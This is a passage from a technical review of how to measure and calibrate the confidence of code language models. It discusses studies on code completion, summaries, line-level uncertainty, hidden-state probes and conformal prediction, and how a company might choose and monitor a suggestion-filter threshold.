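| Passing tests | the right behaviour on test inputs | accepts bugs that the tests miss |

If the correct name is `countLines`, a prediction of `count` has a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%, so its sub-token F1 is 0.67. A prediction of `countBlankLines` scores 0.80, although a function with that name should do something else.

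In their 2024 study, Li and colleagues took the two closest synonyms for each part of a name from WordNet, a dictionary database. Their example lists "tally" and "total" for "count", and "rows" and "stripes" for "lines". Any combination, in any order, counts as an exact match, so `totalStripes` would get full marks for `countLines`. This makes F1 less strict about wording, but WordNet describes ordinary English and doesn't show which synonyms make sense in a program.

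Measuring calibration requires labelling each prediction correct or incorrect, so someone has to decide whether an F1 of 0.67 is high enough to call `count` correct. Li and colleagues avoided this decision by counting only exact matches as correct, as they did for error detection.

### The same completions, marked in two ways

Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, measured how much the definition of correctness matters. They took 1,988 functions from 50 open-source Python projects and had three models fill in a missing line in each. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Codex, and CodeGen2, an open model with 16 billion parameters. Spiess and colleagues marked every completion twice, once by running the project's tests and once by comparing it with the original line.

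The table uses the product of the token probabilities after Platt scaling. Skill is again the percentage by which the Brier score improves on that of a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy.

| Model | Passed the tests | Matched the original | Skill, tests | Skill, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 33% | 24% | 7% | 38% |
| Codex | 33% | 24% | 9% | 43% |
| CodeGen2 | 29% | 20% | 8% | 41% |

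The last two columns use the same completions and raw probabilities. They differ only in how the completions were marked and in the correction fitted to those marks, yet the skill is about five times as high for exact match. The ECE alone would not have shown this difference, because it was between 1% and 4% under both definitions.

Training probably explains most of the difference. Models learn to predict the text that programmers wrote, so their probabilities are a better guide to whether a line matches the original than to whether it works. Completion length alone had a skill of 6% to 9% for exact match, but at most 1% for passing tests.

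A company that checks its score against what programmers originally typed may therefore overestimate how well the score detects broken code. Tests are imperfect too, since about 7% of the completions that exactly matched the original failed them. Spiess and colleagues traced these failures to flaky tests that depend on things like network conditions. They also write that about half of the completions that passed the tests didn't match the original, but their published rates imply about a third.

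Uncorrected confidence was misleading when completions were held to the stricter standard of whether the code worked. Only 52% of completions with an average token probability above 90% passed the tests.

### Whole functions

Spiess and colleagues also had the models write complete Python functions for HumanEval, with 164 problems, and MBPP, of which they used 880. These results for GPT-3.5, before any correction, show the effect of length:

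| Output | Passed | ECE, product | ECE, arithmetic mean | AUC, product | AUC, arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 33% | 15% | 46% | 67% | 68% |
| HumanEval function | 65% | 63% | 23% | 77% | 61% |
| MBPP function | 72% | 71% | 14% | 70% | 56% |

For functions, the ECE of the product almost equals the model's accuracy. It would equal the accuracy if every output had a confidence of zero, so most of the products must have been close to zero. They still ranked functions better than the arithmetic mean did. After Platt scaling, the product had a skill of 15% on HumanEval and 7% on MBPP, while the mean had none. For Codex, however, the mean did slightly better than the product on both benchmarks.

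A correction fitted to one length of output can fail badly on another. Spiess and colleagues fitted Platt scaling to the product for single lines, then applied it to functions. The average skill was −128%, compared with 12% for a correction fitted on functions, and the ECE rose from 8% to 54%. A product near zero suggests an error in a single line but is normal for a function.

Moving from lines to functions changes the task. Spiess and colleagues did not test changes in project, author or date. They also split the examples at random when fitting their corrections, so lines from the same project could appear in both the fitting and the test data.

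A smaller experiment tried to make the correction itself more cautious. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *When to Answer and When to Defer*, changed Platt scaling so that wrong outputs count more when fitting the curve. They tested it on MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests, without any project, author or time shift:

| Correction | DeepSeek-Coder-7B, Brier | DeepSeek-Coder-7B, ECE | CodeLlama-7B, Brier | CodeLlama-7B, ECE |
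|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.273 | 22.3% | 0.220 | 10.8% |
| Platt scaling | 0.224 | 10.3% | 0.248 | 6.2% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.216 | 14.3% | 0.215 | 5.4% |
| Weighted Platt scaling | 0.162 | 7.2% | 0.172 | 4.5% |

For CodeLlama, ordinary Platt scaling lowered the ECE but raised the Brier score to 0.248, close to the 0.25 that results from giving every output a confidence of 50%.

The gains from weighting are hard to explain. Isotonic regression finds the increasing curve with the lowest Brier score on its fitting data, and weighted Platt scaling also produces an increasing curve, so with the same raw score and plenty of data, weighted Platt scaling shouldn't do this much better. Isotonic regression may have overfitted a small sample, or the two corrections may have started from different scores. Rathnasuriya and Yang also report an accuracy above 70% when they kept the most confident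 80% of outputs, but without the accuracy before abstention, we can't tell how much abstaining helped.

### Confidence for code summaries

A code summary can't be tested by running it, so Virk, Devanbu and Ahmed (2024), in *Enhancing Trust in LLM-Generated Code Summaries with Calibrated Confidence Scores*, counted a summary as acceptable if it was similar enough to the one the developer wrote.

Virk and colleagues used human ratings to decide when a generated summary was similar enough to the original. The ratings came from an existing data set of 210 Java methods, in which three people had rated on a four-point scale whether each generated summary resembled the original. Virk and colleagues accepted a summary if its average rating was at least "agree", then looked for thresholds on automatic measures that reproduced these judgements. BERTScore, which compares two texts using a language model's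 embeddings, separated accepted from rejected summaries with an AUC of 86%.

A BERTScore threshold of 0.49 best balanced missing good summaries against accepting bad ones. A strict threshold of 0.89 accepted few bad summaries. A lenient threshold of 0.80 on SentenceBERT, a related measure, missed few good ones.

A summary can be similar to the original and still be false. One with "ascending" where the original has "descending", for example, may get a high similarity score. Virk and colleagues also show a summary that contains no false statements but counts as unacceptable because it omits what the developer thought important.

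For the main experiment they had three models summarise 5,000 Java and 5,000 Python functions. Each prompt included similar functions with their comments, and the confidence was the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The table uses the balanced threshold:

| Language and model | Acceptable | ECE, raw | ECE, rescaled | Skill, raw | Skill, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java, CodeLlama-70B | 26% | 31% | 3% | −40% | 10% |
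| Java, DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 23% | 34% | 2% | −53% | 11% |
| Java, GPT-3.5 | 19% | 49% | 3% | −152% | 5% |
| Python, CodeLlama-70B | 23% | 31% | 1% | −45% | 11% |
| Python, DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 20% | 34% | 1% | −65% | 8% |
| Python, GPT-3.5 | 13% | 68% | 1% | −394% | 3% |

Platt scaling removed nearly all the calibration error, but the corrected confidence was only modestly better than giving every summary the same number, with a skill score of 3% to 11%.

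Virk and colleagues always fitted the correction on some repositories and applied it to others, so their experiment comes closer to testing project shift than that of Spiess and colleagues. However, they did not control which repositories the models were trained on, and they did not test author or time shift.

A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't guarantee good calibration within each repository, because errors in different repositories can cancel out. Suppose 40% of summaries are acceptable in one repository and 10% in another with the same number of summaries. If every summary gets a confidence of 25%, the ECE across both is zero, although the confidence is 15 points too low in the first repository and 15 points too high in the second.

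The threshold changed the results as well. For this comparison the prompts also included facts from program analysis, such as the types of variables:

| Language and model | Strict: acceptable | Strict: skill | Balanced: acceptable | Balanced: skill | Lenient: acceptable | Lenient: skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java, CodeLlama-70B | 6% | 22% | 28% | 8% | 25% | 8% |
| Java, DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 4% | 35% | 24% | 11% | 22% | 12% |
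| Python, CodeLlama-70B | 5% | 27% | 26% | 19% | 24% | 18% |
| Python, GPT-3.5 | 0% | 0% | 14% | 1% | 10% | 1% |

For CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder, skill was highest under the strict threshold, which requires a summary to be nearly a copy of the original. Exact match in code completion gave a similar result, possibly for the same reason. Memorised public comments could also contribute. Virk and colleagues point out that a low success rate can itself raise the skill score.

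Almost none of GPT-3.5's Python summaries met the strict threshold, so giving every summary a confidence near zero was enough to get an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0%, with no skill at predicting which summaries would meet it.

Virk and colleagues also found that tokens get easier to predict as a summary goes on. In CodeLlama's Java summaries, the median token probability was above 0.9 after about 20 tokens. These later tokens raise the average and hide low probabilities earlier in the summary, so using only the first few tokens improved the Brier score significantly in some settings. However, the early tokens also include harmless choices of wording, such as whether to begin with "Counts" or "Returns", and using only four tokens discarded useful information in one setting.

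### Asking the model

A model can also score its own output after generating it. One method is to prompt it for a confidence percentage. Another, often written P(True), uses the probability the model assigns to the answer "True", much like the "yes" probability in Campos and colleagues' experiments.

In experiments by Spiess and colleagues, GPT-3.5 judged the correctness of self-contained functions better than that of lines in real projects. Its probability of "True", divided by the total for "True" and "False", had an AUC of 74% on HumanEval and 73% on MBPP, but 53% on lines. The percentage that GPT-3.5 stated had an AUC of 53% to 60% on all three. The model may have judged lines so poorly because a line's correctness often depends on code elsewhere in the project.

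Spiess and colleagues added five earlier completions to the prompt and labelled each as having passed or failed its tests. With randomly chosen examples, the skill score for line completion was still zero after rescaling. With examples similar to the new case, it rose to 15%, the highest of any uncertainty score they tried on this task. However, the similar examples could come from the same project, and a new customer has no labelled completions to use.

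Models could not reliably assess their own summaries. When Virk and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether its summaries were good, 94% of its confidences were above 0.9, and rescaling gave nearly all of them the same value. Asking the models for a rating from 1 to 4 didn't produce good calibration either.

*When Uncertainty Isn’t Enough*, by Lalwani, Rakasi and colleagues, compares five scores on three small code models, using HumanEval and BigCodeBench, a benchmark of tasks that call software libraries. P(True) over several samples correlated most strongly with correctness. The other four, which included stated confidence and average token entropy, correlated only weakly. The abstract doesn't mention any project, author or time shift.

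The models then used the scores to try to correct themselves. Regenerating uncertain programs lowered accuracy in 11 of 12 configurations, by 3 to 10 percentage points. Adjusting how the model chose tokens according to its uncertainty lowered accuracy in 10 of 12. Regeneration based on verifying the program raised accuracy by 6 to 26 points on HumanEval and 8 to 20 on BigCodeBench.

Retrying the outputs flagged by a weak uncertainty score can lower accuracy. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 problems, and the score flags 40 outputs, 20 of which are correct. The flagged problems are harder than average, so the model solves only 16 of them on a second attempt, and accuracy falls from 60% to 56%. Running the flagged programs could identify the 20 correct answers, so the model would retry only the other 20. Lalwani and colleagues suggest using uncertainty scores to decide when such a check is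 worth running.

### Confidence for individual lines

With only one confidence score for a 30-line function, a programmer can't tell where to look. In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) tried to give each line and token its own score.

Gros and Devanbu first needed to know which lines were wrong. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote functions for up to 1,775 problems, and tests showed which functions failed. Stronger models then tried to repair the failed functions with as few changes as possible. Gros and Devanbu kept the smallest repair that passed the tests and counted a line as wrong if the repair changed it. When no repair worked, they compared the function with a reference solution, if there was one.

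They compared four kinds of score:

- The lowest token probability in the line.
- Agreement among samples. They generated five more versions of the function and counted how often each token survived. A token that appears in the same place in three of the five gets a confidence of 60%, and a line gets the average of its tokens.
- A confidence that the model states for each line.
- A probe, which is a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that it computes for each token. One probe read the hidden states of a model with 0.5 billion parameters and another those of a model with 7 billion.

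The next table shows skill after rescaling for code generated by GPT-4o. The first two columns mix problems from all four benchmarks. The last two use only RepoCod, whose functions come from popular GitHub projects, with probes trained only on the other three benchmarks.

| Score for each line | AUC, mixed | Skill, mixed | AUC, RepoCod | Skill, RepoCod |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | 61% | 3% | 63% | 4% |
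| Agreement among samples | 72% | 13% | 75% | 19% |
| Stated confidence | 75% | 17% | 63% | 3% |
| Probe, 0.5 billion | 76% | 19% | 66% | 8% |
| Probe, 7 billion | 78% | 22% | 63% | 5% |

The probes did best when their training data included similar problems, but agreement among samples was clearly better on real projects. Agreement was also best on RepoCod for Qwen2.5-Coder, with an AUC of 71%. Its scores still had to be rescaled using labelled examples from RepoCod, because their skill for GPT-4o was −2% before rescaling.

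Two features of the test may make these scores look better than they are. As in the experiments of Campos and colleagues, a score can have a good AUC because it separates hard problems from easy ones, even if it doesn't locate the faulty line. The marking of faulty lines in RepoCod is also coarse. For 84 of the 149 failed GPT-4o functions with marked lines, the marks came from a reference solution, and on average 64% of the tokens in those functions didn't match it. Many lines in those functions count as wrong only because the reference solves the problem differently.

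The samples can agree on a mistake, such as an outdated library call, just as the members of an ensemble can. Two correct programs that are written differently will count as disagreement unless the tester compares what they do when run.

Moving from benchmark problems to GitHub functions changes the kind of task and the prompt as well as the source of the code, so this isn't a clean test of project shift. Gros and Devanbu did not test author or time shift. They note that GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder were already behind the best models at the time of the study in 2025.

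### Why probes can fail on new tasks

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, examined a simpler kind of probe. It averages the hidden states of correct programs, averages those of wrong ones, and takes the difference:

v = average(correct) − average(wrong)

The score of a new program is how far its hidden state points in the direction v.

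The difference between the average hidden states of correct and wrong programs can include features unrelated to correctness. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, the first reflecting a fault and the second reflecting length. If correct programs average (3, 1) and wrong ones average (1, 4), the difference v is (2, −3), so short programs get higher scores. On a new task, a correct but long program at (3, 6) scores 2 × 3 − 3 × 6 = −12, while a wrong but short one at (1, 2) scores −4, so the probe would choose the wrong one.

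Ribeiro and colleagues tested four models with seven to eight billion parameters. The probe had to pick the correct program from four candidates, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. These are averages over all the ways of building the probe:

| Data used to build the probe | Tested on HumanEval | Tested on BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| The same benchmark | 50% | 52% |
| MBPP+ | 43% | 35% |
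| Problems written by a language model | 42% | 22% |

On BigCodeBench, a probe built from generated problems did no better than guessing. In earlier experiments, Campos and colleagues also found that predictors based on internal states lost accuracy on a new language or kind of task.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried to remove irrelevant differences by inserting one small bug into each of a set of correct BigCodeBench programs, so that the two versions differed only in the fault. Probes built from these pairs reached 83% on new pairs of the same kind, but only 20% when choosing among the benchmark's four candidates. Probes built from ordinary failed attempts reached 57%. A model's real mistakes often involve a different approach to the whole problem, so detecting them is different from spotting a single altered line.

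The best way to build the probe also changed with the benchmark. Averaging the hidden states over the whole program worked better on BigCodeBench, while using only the last token worked better on HumanEval. For the probes built from inserted bugs, choosing the layer with labelled BigCodeBench examples raised accuracy from 20% to 33%. These experiments measure ranking rather than calibration, and they change the benchmark without isolating project, author or time. A company using a probe on a new customer's code would still need labelled examples from that code to choose the probe's settings and check that it works.

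## Deciding whether a score is good enough to use

Before a company releases a completion filter, it needs to know how many wrong suggestions the filter will let through on unfamiliar code. An AUC or a calibration error isn't enough, because neither describes the suggestions that the filter accepts. In *Beyond Confidence*, Rathnasuriya and Yang recommend setting a limit on the error rate among accepted outputs. The company then picks the threshold that accepts the most outputs while staying within that limit on validation data, and applies it unchanged to test data. If the tool will be used on code from new projects, authors or dates, the test data has to reflect the same change.

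### What to settle before the test

The company first has to decide what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose a right token saves the programmer 3 seconds and a wrong one costs 12 on average, because programmers accept some wrong tokens and have to debug them later. A suggestion with probability p of being right is then worth showing if

3p > 12(1 − p)

which means that p must be above 80%.

The break-even point is much lower if programmers notice and reject every bad suggestion, because then they lose only the time it takes to read it. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, derived a threshold for the probability that a programmer accepts a suggestion from GitHub Copilot:

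threshold = (checking time + waiting time) ÷ (writing time after a rejection − editing time after an acceptance)

Suppose a suggestion appears without delay, and a programmer takes 2 seconds to check it, 4 seconds to edit it if they accept it, and 10 seconds to write the code themselves if they don't. The suggestion is then worth showing if it has more than a one-in-three chance of acceptance. These times are hard to predict, though. The best model that Mozannar and colleagues built for checking time explained only 13% of its variation. The company should therefore try several plausible sets of times and see whether its decision changes.

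The company must also define a correct output in advance. For single tokens, it can use the token the programmer eventually typed. For longer outputs, it must decide how to count code it can't test. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* counted patches that failed to build as insecure, so part of the high calibration error on whole repositories may come from broken builds.

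The company then needs to choose the threshold using old code that the model wasn't trained on, and test it on code from whole projects, authors or later periods. If it adjusts the threshold after seeing the test results, it needs new projects for another test.

Finally, the score has to beat simpler ones when each keeps the same number of outputs. The most important comparison is with plain softmax confidence, followed by output length and a constant score. In one comparison from Lin and colleagues' code-revision study, a fitted score did about as well as never abstaining and giving every revision the model's overall accuracy as its confidence. If the test measures success by acceptance, usage data can provide more baselines. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) considers records such as the type of editor and the time taken to generate a suggestion.

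### An invented example from start to finish

Suppose the company tests plain softmax confidence, after temperature scaling, on 1,000 tokens from 20 known projects and 1,000 from 20 new ones. It sets the threshold at 80%, the break-even point, using only the known projects:

| Confidence | Known projects: right / all | Accuracy | New projects: right / all | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 288 / 300 | 96% | 220 / 250 | 88% |
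| 80% to 95% | 252 / 300 | 84% | 201 / 290 | 69% |
| All shown | 540 / 600 | 90% | 421 / 540 | 78% |
| Below 80%, hidden | 160 / 400 | 40% | 179 / 460 | 39% |

If all outputs are independent, the margin of error for the shown suggestions is about 2.4 points on known projects and 3.5 on new ones, so the fall from 90% to 78% is too large to be due to chance.

The filter hid only 60 more suggestions on new projects than on known ones, and the number of wrong suggestions shown rose from 60 to 119. The shown suggestions save 540 × 3 − 60 × 12 = 900 seconds on known projects but lose 165 seconds on new ones.

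The company also tries other methods of choosing which 540 outputs from the new projects to keep. Choosing at random gives an accuracy of 60%, choosing the shortest tokens gives 64%, and using an ensemble of five models gives 79%. Softmax confidence is clearly useful, and the ensemble would add only about five correct suggestions while requiring five times the computation.

The company labels another 200 outputs from the new projects, ten from each, and finds the same proportions. In the top group 44 of 50 are right, and in the middle group 40 of 58. A correction fitted to these labels lowers the two groups' stated confidence to about 88% and 69%. The middle group is now below the break-even point, so the editor hides it. Of the 1,000 test outputs, the editor shows 250 with an accuracy of 88%, which saves 300 seconds instead of losing 165.

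After recalibration, the editor shows 25% of its suggestions instead of 60%, and its 540 highest-scoring suggestions are the same as before. Recalibration can't bring back the original performance. To restore it, the company needs a score that ranks outputs better or a model that makes fewer mistakes.

The 200 labels would also be weak evidence without the larger test, because the top group has only 50 outputs. That gives a margin of error of 9 points, so the true accuracy could be as low as 79%, just below break-even. Once the company has fitted a correction to these 20 projects, the projects count as old code. The company can use them to set a threshold for the next customer, but it needs other projects to test that threshold.

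### Why 1,000 examples can carry the information of 290

Examples from one project are not independent. If a project has an unusual helper function, the model may get it wrong everywhere it occurs, and 30 such errors mostly tell the company about one function. Suppose there are n examples in total, m from each project, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two examples from the same project. Then the number of independent examples that would give an equally precise estimate is

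effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

A correlation of 0.05 looks negligible, but it matters a great deal when each project supplies many examples:

| Projects | Examples from each | Total | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 290 |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 385 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 690 |

Spreading 1,000 labels over 100 projects instead of 20 more than doubles the effective number of labels, whereas collecting ten times as many labels from the same 20 projects adds little.

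In the example, the 540 suggestions shown on new projects average about 27 per project, so the margin of error grows from 3.5 to 5.3 points. The true accuracy could be from 73% to 83%. That is still clearly below 90%, but the company can no longer be sure that showing all 540 wastes time. The decision to hide the middle group is better supported, because that group's accuracy is between 62% and 76%, while the top group's is between 83% and 93%.

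The company won't know the correlation in advance, but it can find the margin by resampling whole projects. It draws 20 projects at random from its 20, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the accuracy of the shown suggestions in that draw, repeats this 500 times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. To compare two scores, it calculates both on each draw and looks at the difference. This doesn't work well with only a handful of projects, because it's hard to judge from five projects how different a sixth might be. The same goes for authors and periods. A test on a single later release, for instance, is one example of time shift, however many functions the release contains.

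Treating lines of code from the same repository as independent can change a study's conclusion. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) examined whether programmers change code from AI agents sooner than code from people. It compared 22 ways of analysing code by Devin, an autonomous agent, across repositories. When it treated lines as independent, 15 of the analyses found that programmers changed Devin's code sooner, but only 3 did when it allowed for lines from one repository resembling each other. In one model, the standard error rose from 0.008 to 0.38, so 644,177 lines carried about as much information as 300 independent ones.

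### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

The procedure so far only estimates the error rate. Conformal prediction guarantees that a set of answers, rather than a single answer, contains the right one with a probability chosen in advance, such as 90%.

Suppose the company has 99 labelled completions. For each, it calculates one minus the probability the model gave the right token. It then takes the 90th smallest result, which might be 0.85. For a new completion, the set includes every token with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives `count` 0.67, `size` 0.24 and `total` 0.09, the set contains `count` and `size`.

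This works because, if the new completion comes from the same source as the other 99, its result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the first 90, in which case the set contains the right token. The model doesn't have to be well calibrated, although a poor model produces larger sets.

This assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new example could swap places with any of the old ones without changing the probabilities. A new project breaks this assumption. If the right token has a probability below 0.15 in 20% of a customer's completions, the sets contain it only 80% of the time.

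Even without a shift, the guarantee doesn't apply to the suggestions that a filter shows when they are taken on their own. Suppose the editor shows a token only when it is the only one in its set, which happens in 500 of 1,000 completions. About 100 of the 1,000 sets miss the right token, and all of these could be among the 500. In that case, about 80% of the shown suggestions would be right.

The company can adjust for shift by giving more weight to old examples that resemble the new code. To find the weights, it trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, which requires no labels from the customer. If the training data has equal numbers of both, an old example to which the classifier assigns an 80% probability of being new gets a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, and one at 20% gets 0.25. The company then uses the weighted examples to set the 90% cut-off.

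Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, adapted this to language models. They represented each prompt as 384 numbers and calculated the weights from those. They also limited the influence of extreme weights, which could otherwise make a set include every possible answer. They tested 16 open models on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions, setting the cut-off on one subject and testing it on another for 272 ordered pairs of subjects. With a target of 90% coverage, ordinary conformal prediction fell well short on some pairs for every model, and for several models it missed on more than half. Reweighting raised the median coverage for every model but made the sets moderately larger.

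They did not test code, where two problems could be worse. Weighting the examples assumes that the same input still has the same right answer, but a customer who has replaced a helper function may need a different token after identical code. Weighting also reduces the effective sample size. If 10 of 100 old examples have a weight of 4 and the rest 0.25, the 100 examples are equivalent to only about 24 equally weighted ones. The method's guarantee allows for some loss of coverage, but the company can't calculate that loss without labels from the new project.

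Existing conformal methods for code mostly address the problem that a program can have many correct versions. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression* (2025) aims to produce a set of outputs in which at least one is acceptable, such as a program that passes its tests. *PAC Prediction Sets for Large Language Models of Code* (2023) instead represents the set as a program with parts missing. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-based Code Generation* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) extends this second approach. Its method removes uncertain parts of a program's syntax tree so that, with high confidence, some way of filling the gaps gives a correct program.

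On three Python benchmarks, the sets met their coverage targets on average, and the method removed up to 24.5% less code than the earlier method. But Xu and colleagues split each benchmark at random, so the calibration and test problems came from the same source. A partial program can also be correct without being useful, since an empty one can be completed into any program. In one setting with a coverage target of 85.5%, the method removed 72% of the syntax tree.

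Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation*, used a similar guarantee to decide when a model should refuse a task. Their method generates several programs, runs them on tests that the model also writes, and abstains if the programs behave too differently. The guarantee assumes that new tasks come from the same source as the old ones. Zhou and colleagues report that their rules transferred well between data sets, but both benchmarks consist of short Python problems, so switching between them is a much smaller change than moving to a new company's codebase.

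Both of these methods use statistical tests to choose thresholds, and the company can do the same for its filter. In the invented example, 60 of the 600 shown suggestions on known projects were wrong. If the true error rate were 13%, a sample this size would have so few errors less than 2% of the time. The company can therefore claim an error rate below 13% on such projects, but not below 10%. This calculation treats outputs as independent, so the claim would be weaker if they were clustered.

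### Monitoring after release

Once the filter is in use, the editor can record which suggestions programmers accept, edit or delete. These records are easy to collect, but they don't directly measure whether the suggestions are correct.

Acceptance rates cover only the suggestions that programmers see. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports that at JetBrains, which makes programming editors, about 31% of generated completions were shown and programmers accepted about 31% of those. A filter can raise the acceptance rate without helping programmers, for example by showing only closing brackets. In the JetBrains trials, filters raised the acceptance rate by 33% to 48% in three languages, while the share of code written by completion fell by 10% to 14%. The fall was not statistically significant, with 62 to 151 users in each group, but it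 matched earlier offline tests. De Moor and colleagues tested significance by resampling users, because completions from the same user are not independent.

Whether programmers accept a suggestion depends on what they are doing as well as on the suggestion itself. Mozannar and colleagues asked 21 programmers to label what they had been doing when each suggestion appeared, such as thinking or checking documentation. A model given these labels predicted acceptance correctly 84% of the time, compared with 62% without them. The acceptance rate may therefore fall only because programmers have moved on to a different kind of work.

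Developers' behaviour after accepting a completion is also hard to interpret. Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, tracked completions accepted by 1,141 developers, who abandoned 31% of the completions within 15 minutes. This suggests that counting every acceptance as a success would overstate accuracy. However, 56% of the recorded edits changed what the code did, for example by adding a method. The original completion may have been correct in those cases, so counting every edit as a failure would understate accuracy. *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (2026) found that a smaller share of completions survived in finished programs, where 14% of 452 accepted completions remained intact and programmers had discarded 62%.

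Whether a line counts as changed depends on how the company tracks it. Rahman and colleagues found that 64.5% of a sample of human-written lines appeared to change when they tracked lines by position in the file, but only 29.0% did when they followed each line through moves and renames.

A better source of labels is a small random sample of suggestions that nobody sees. The company could pick 1% of all suggestions before the filter runs, hide them whatever their confidence, and compare them with what programmers type. The hidden suggestions can't influence the programmers, and the sample includes outputs on both sides of the threshold. JetBrains has to switch off its existing filters to collect unbiased training data, which makes the editor worse for the users involved. Withholding 1% of suggestions would be less disruptive. For multi-line completions, the company would have to run tests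 as well.

The company should repeat the full test whenever it changes the model, because the old threshold was chosen for the old model's probabilities. A new programming language or a major library update is also a good reason to retest. Otherwise, it can check the hidden sample every month and retest if accuracy for outputs scoring above the threshold falls too close to break-even. If each monthly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%. Waiting for a second bad month before changing the filter avoids responding to most false alarms, but leaves a faulty filter in place for a month longer.
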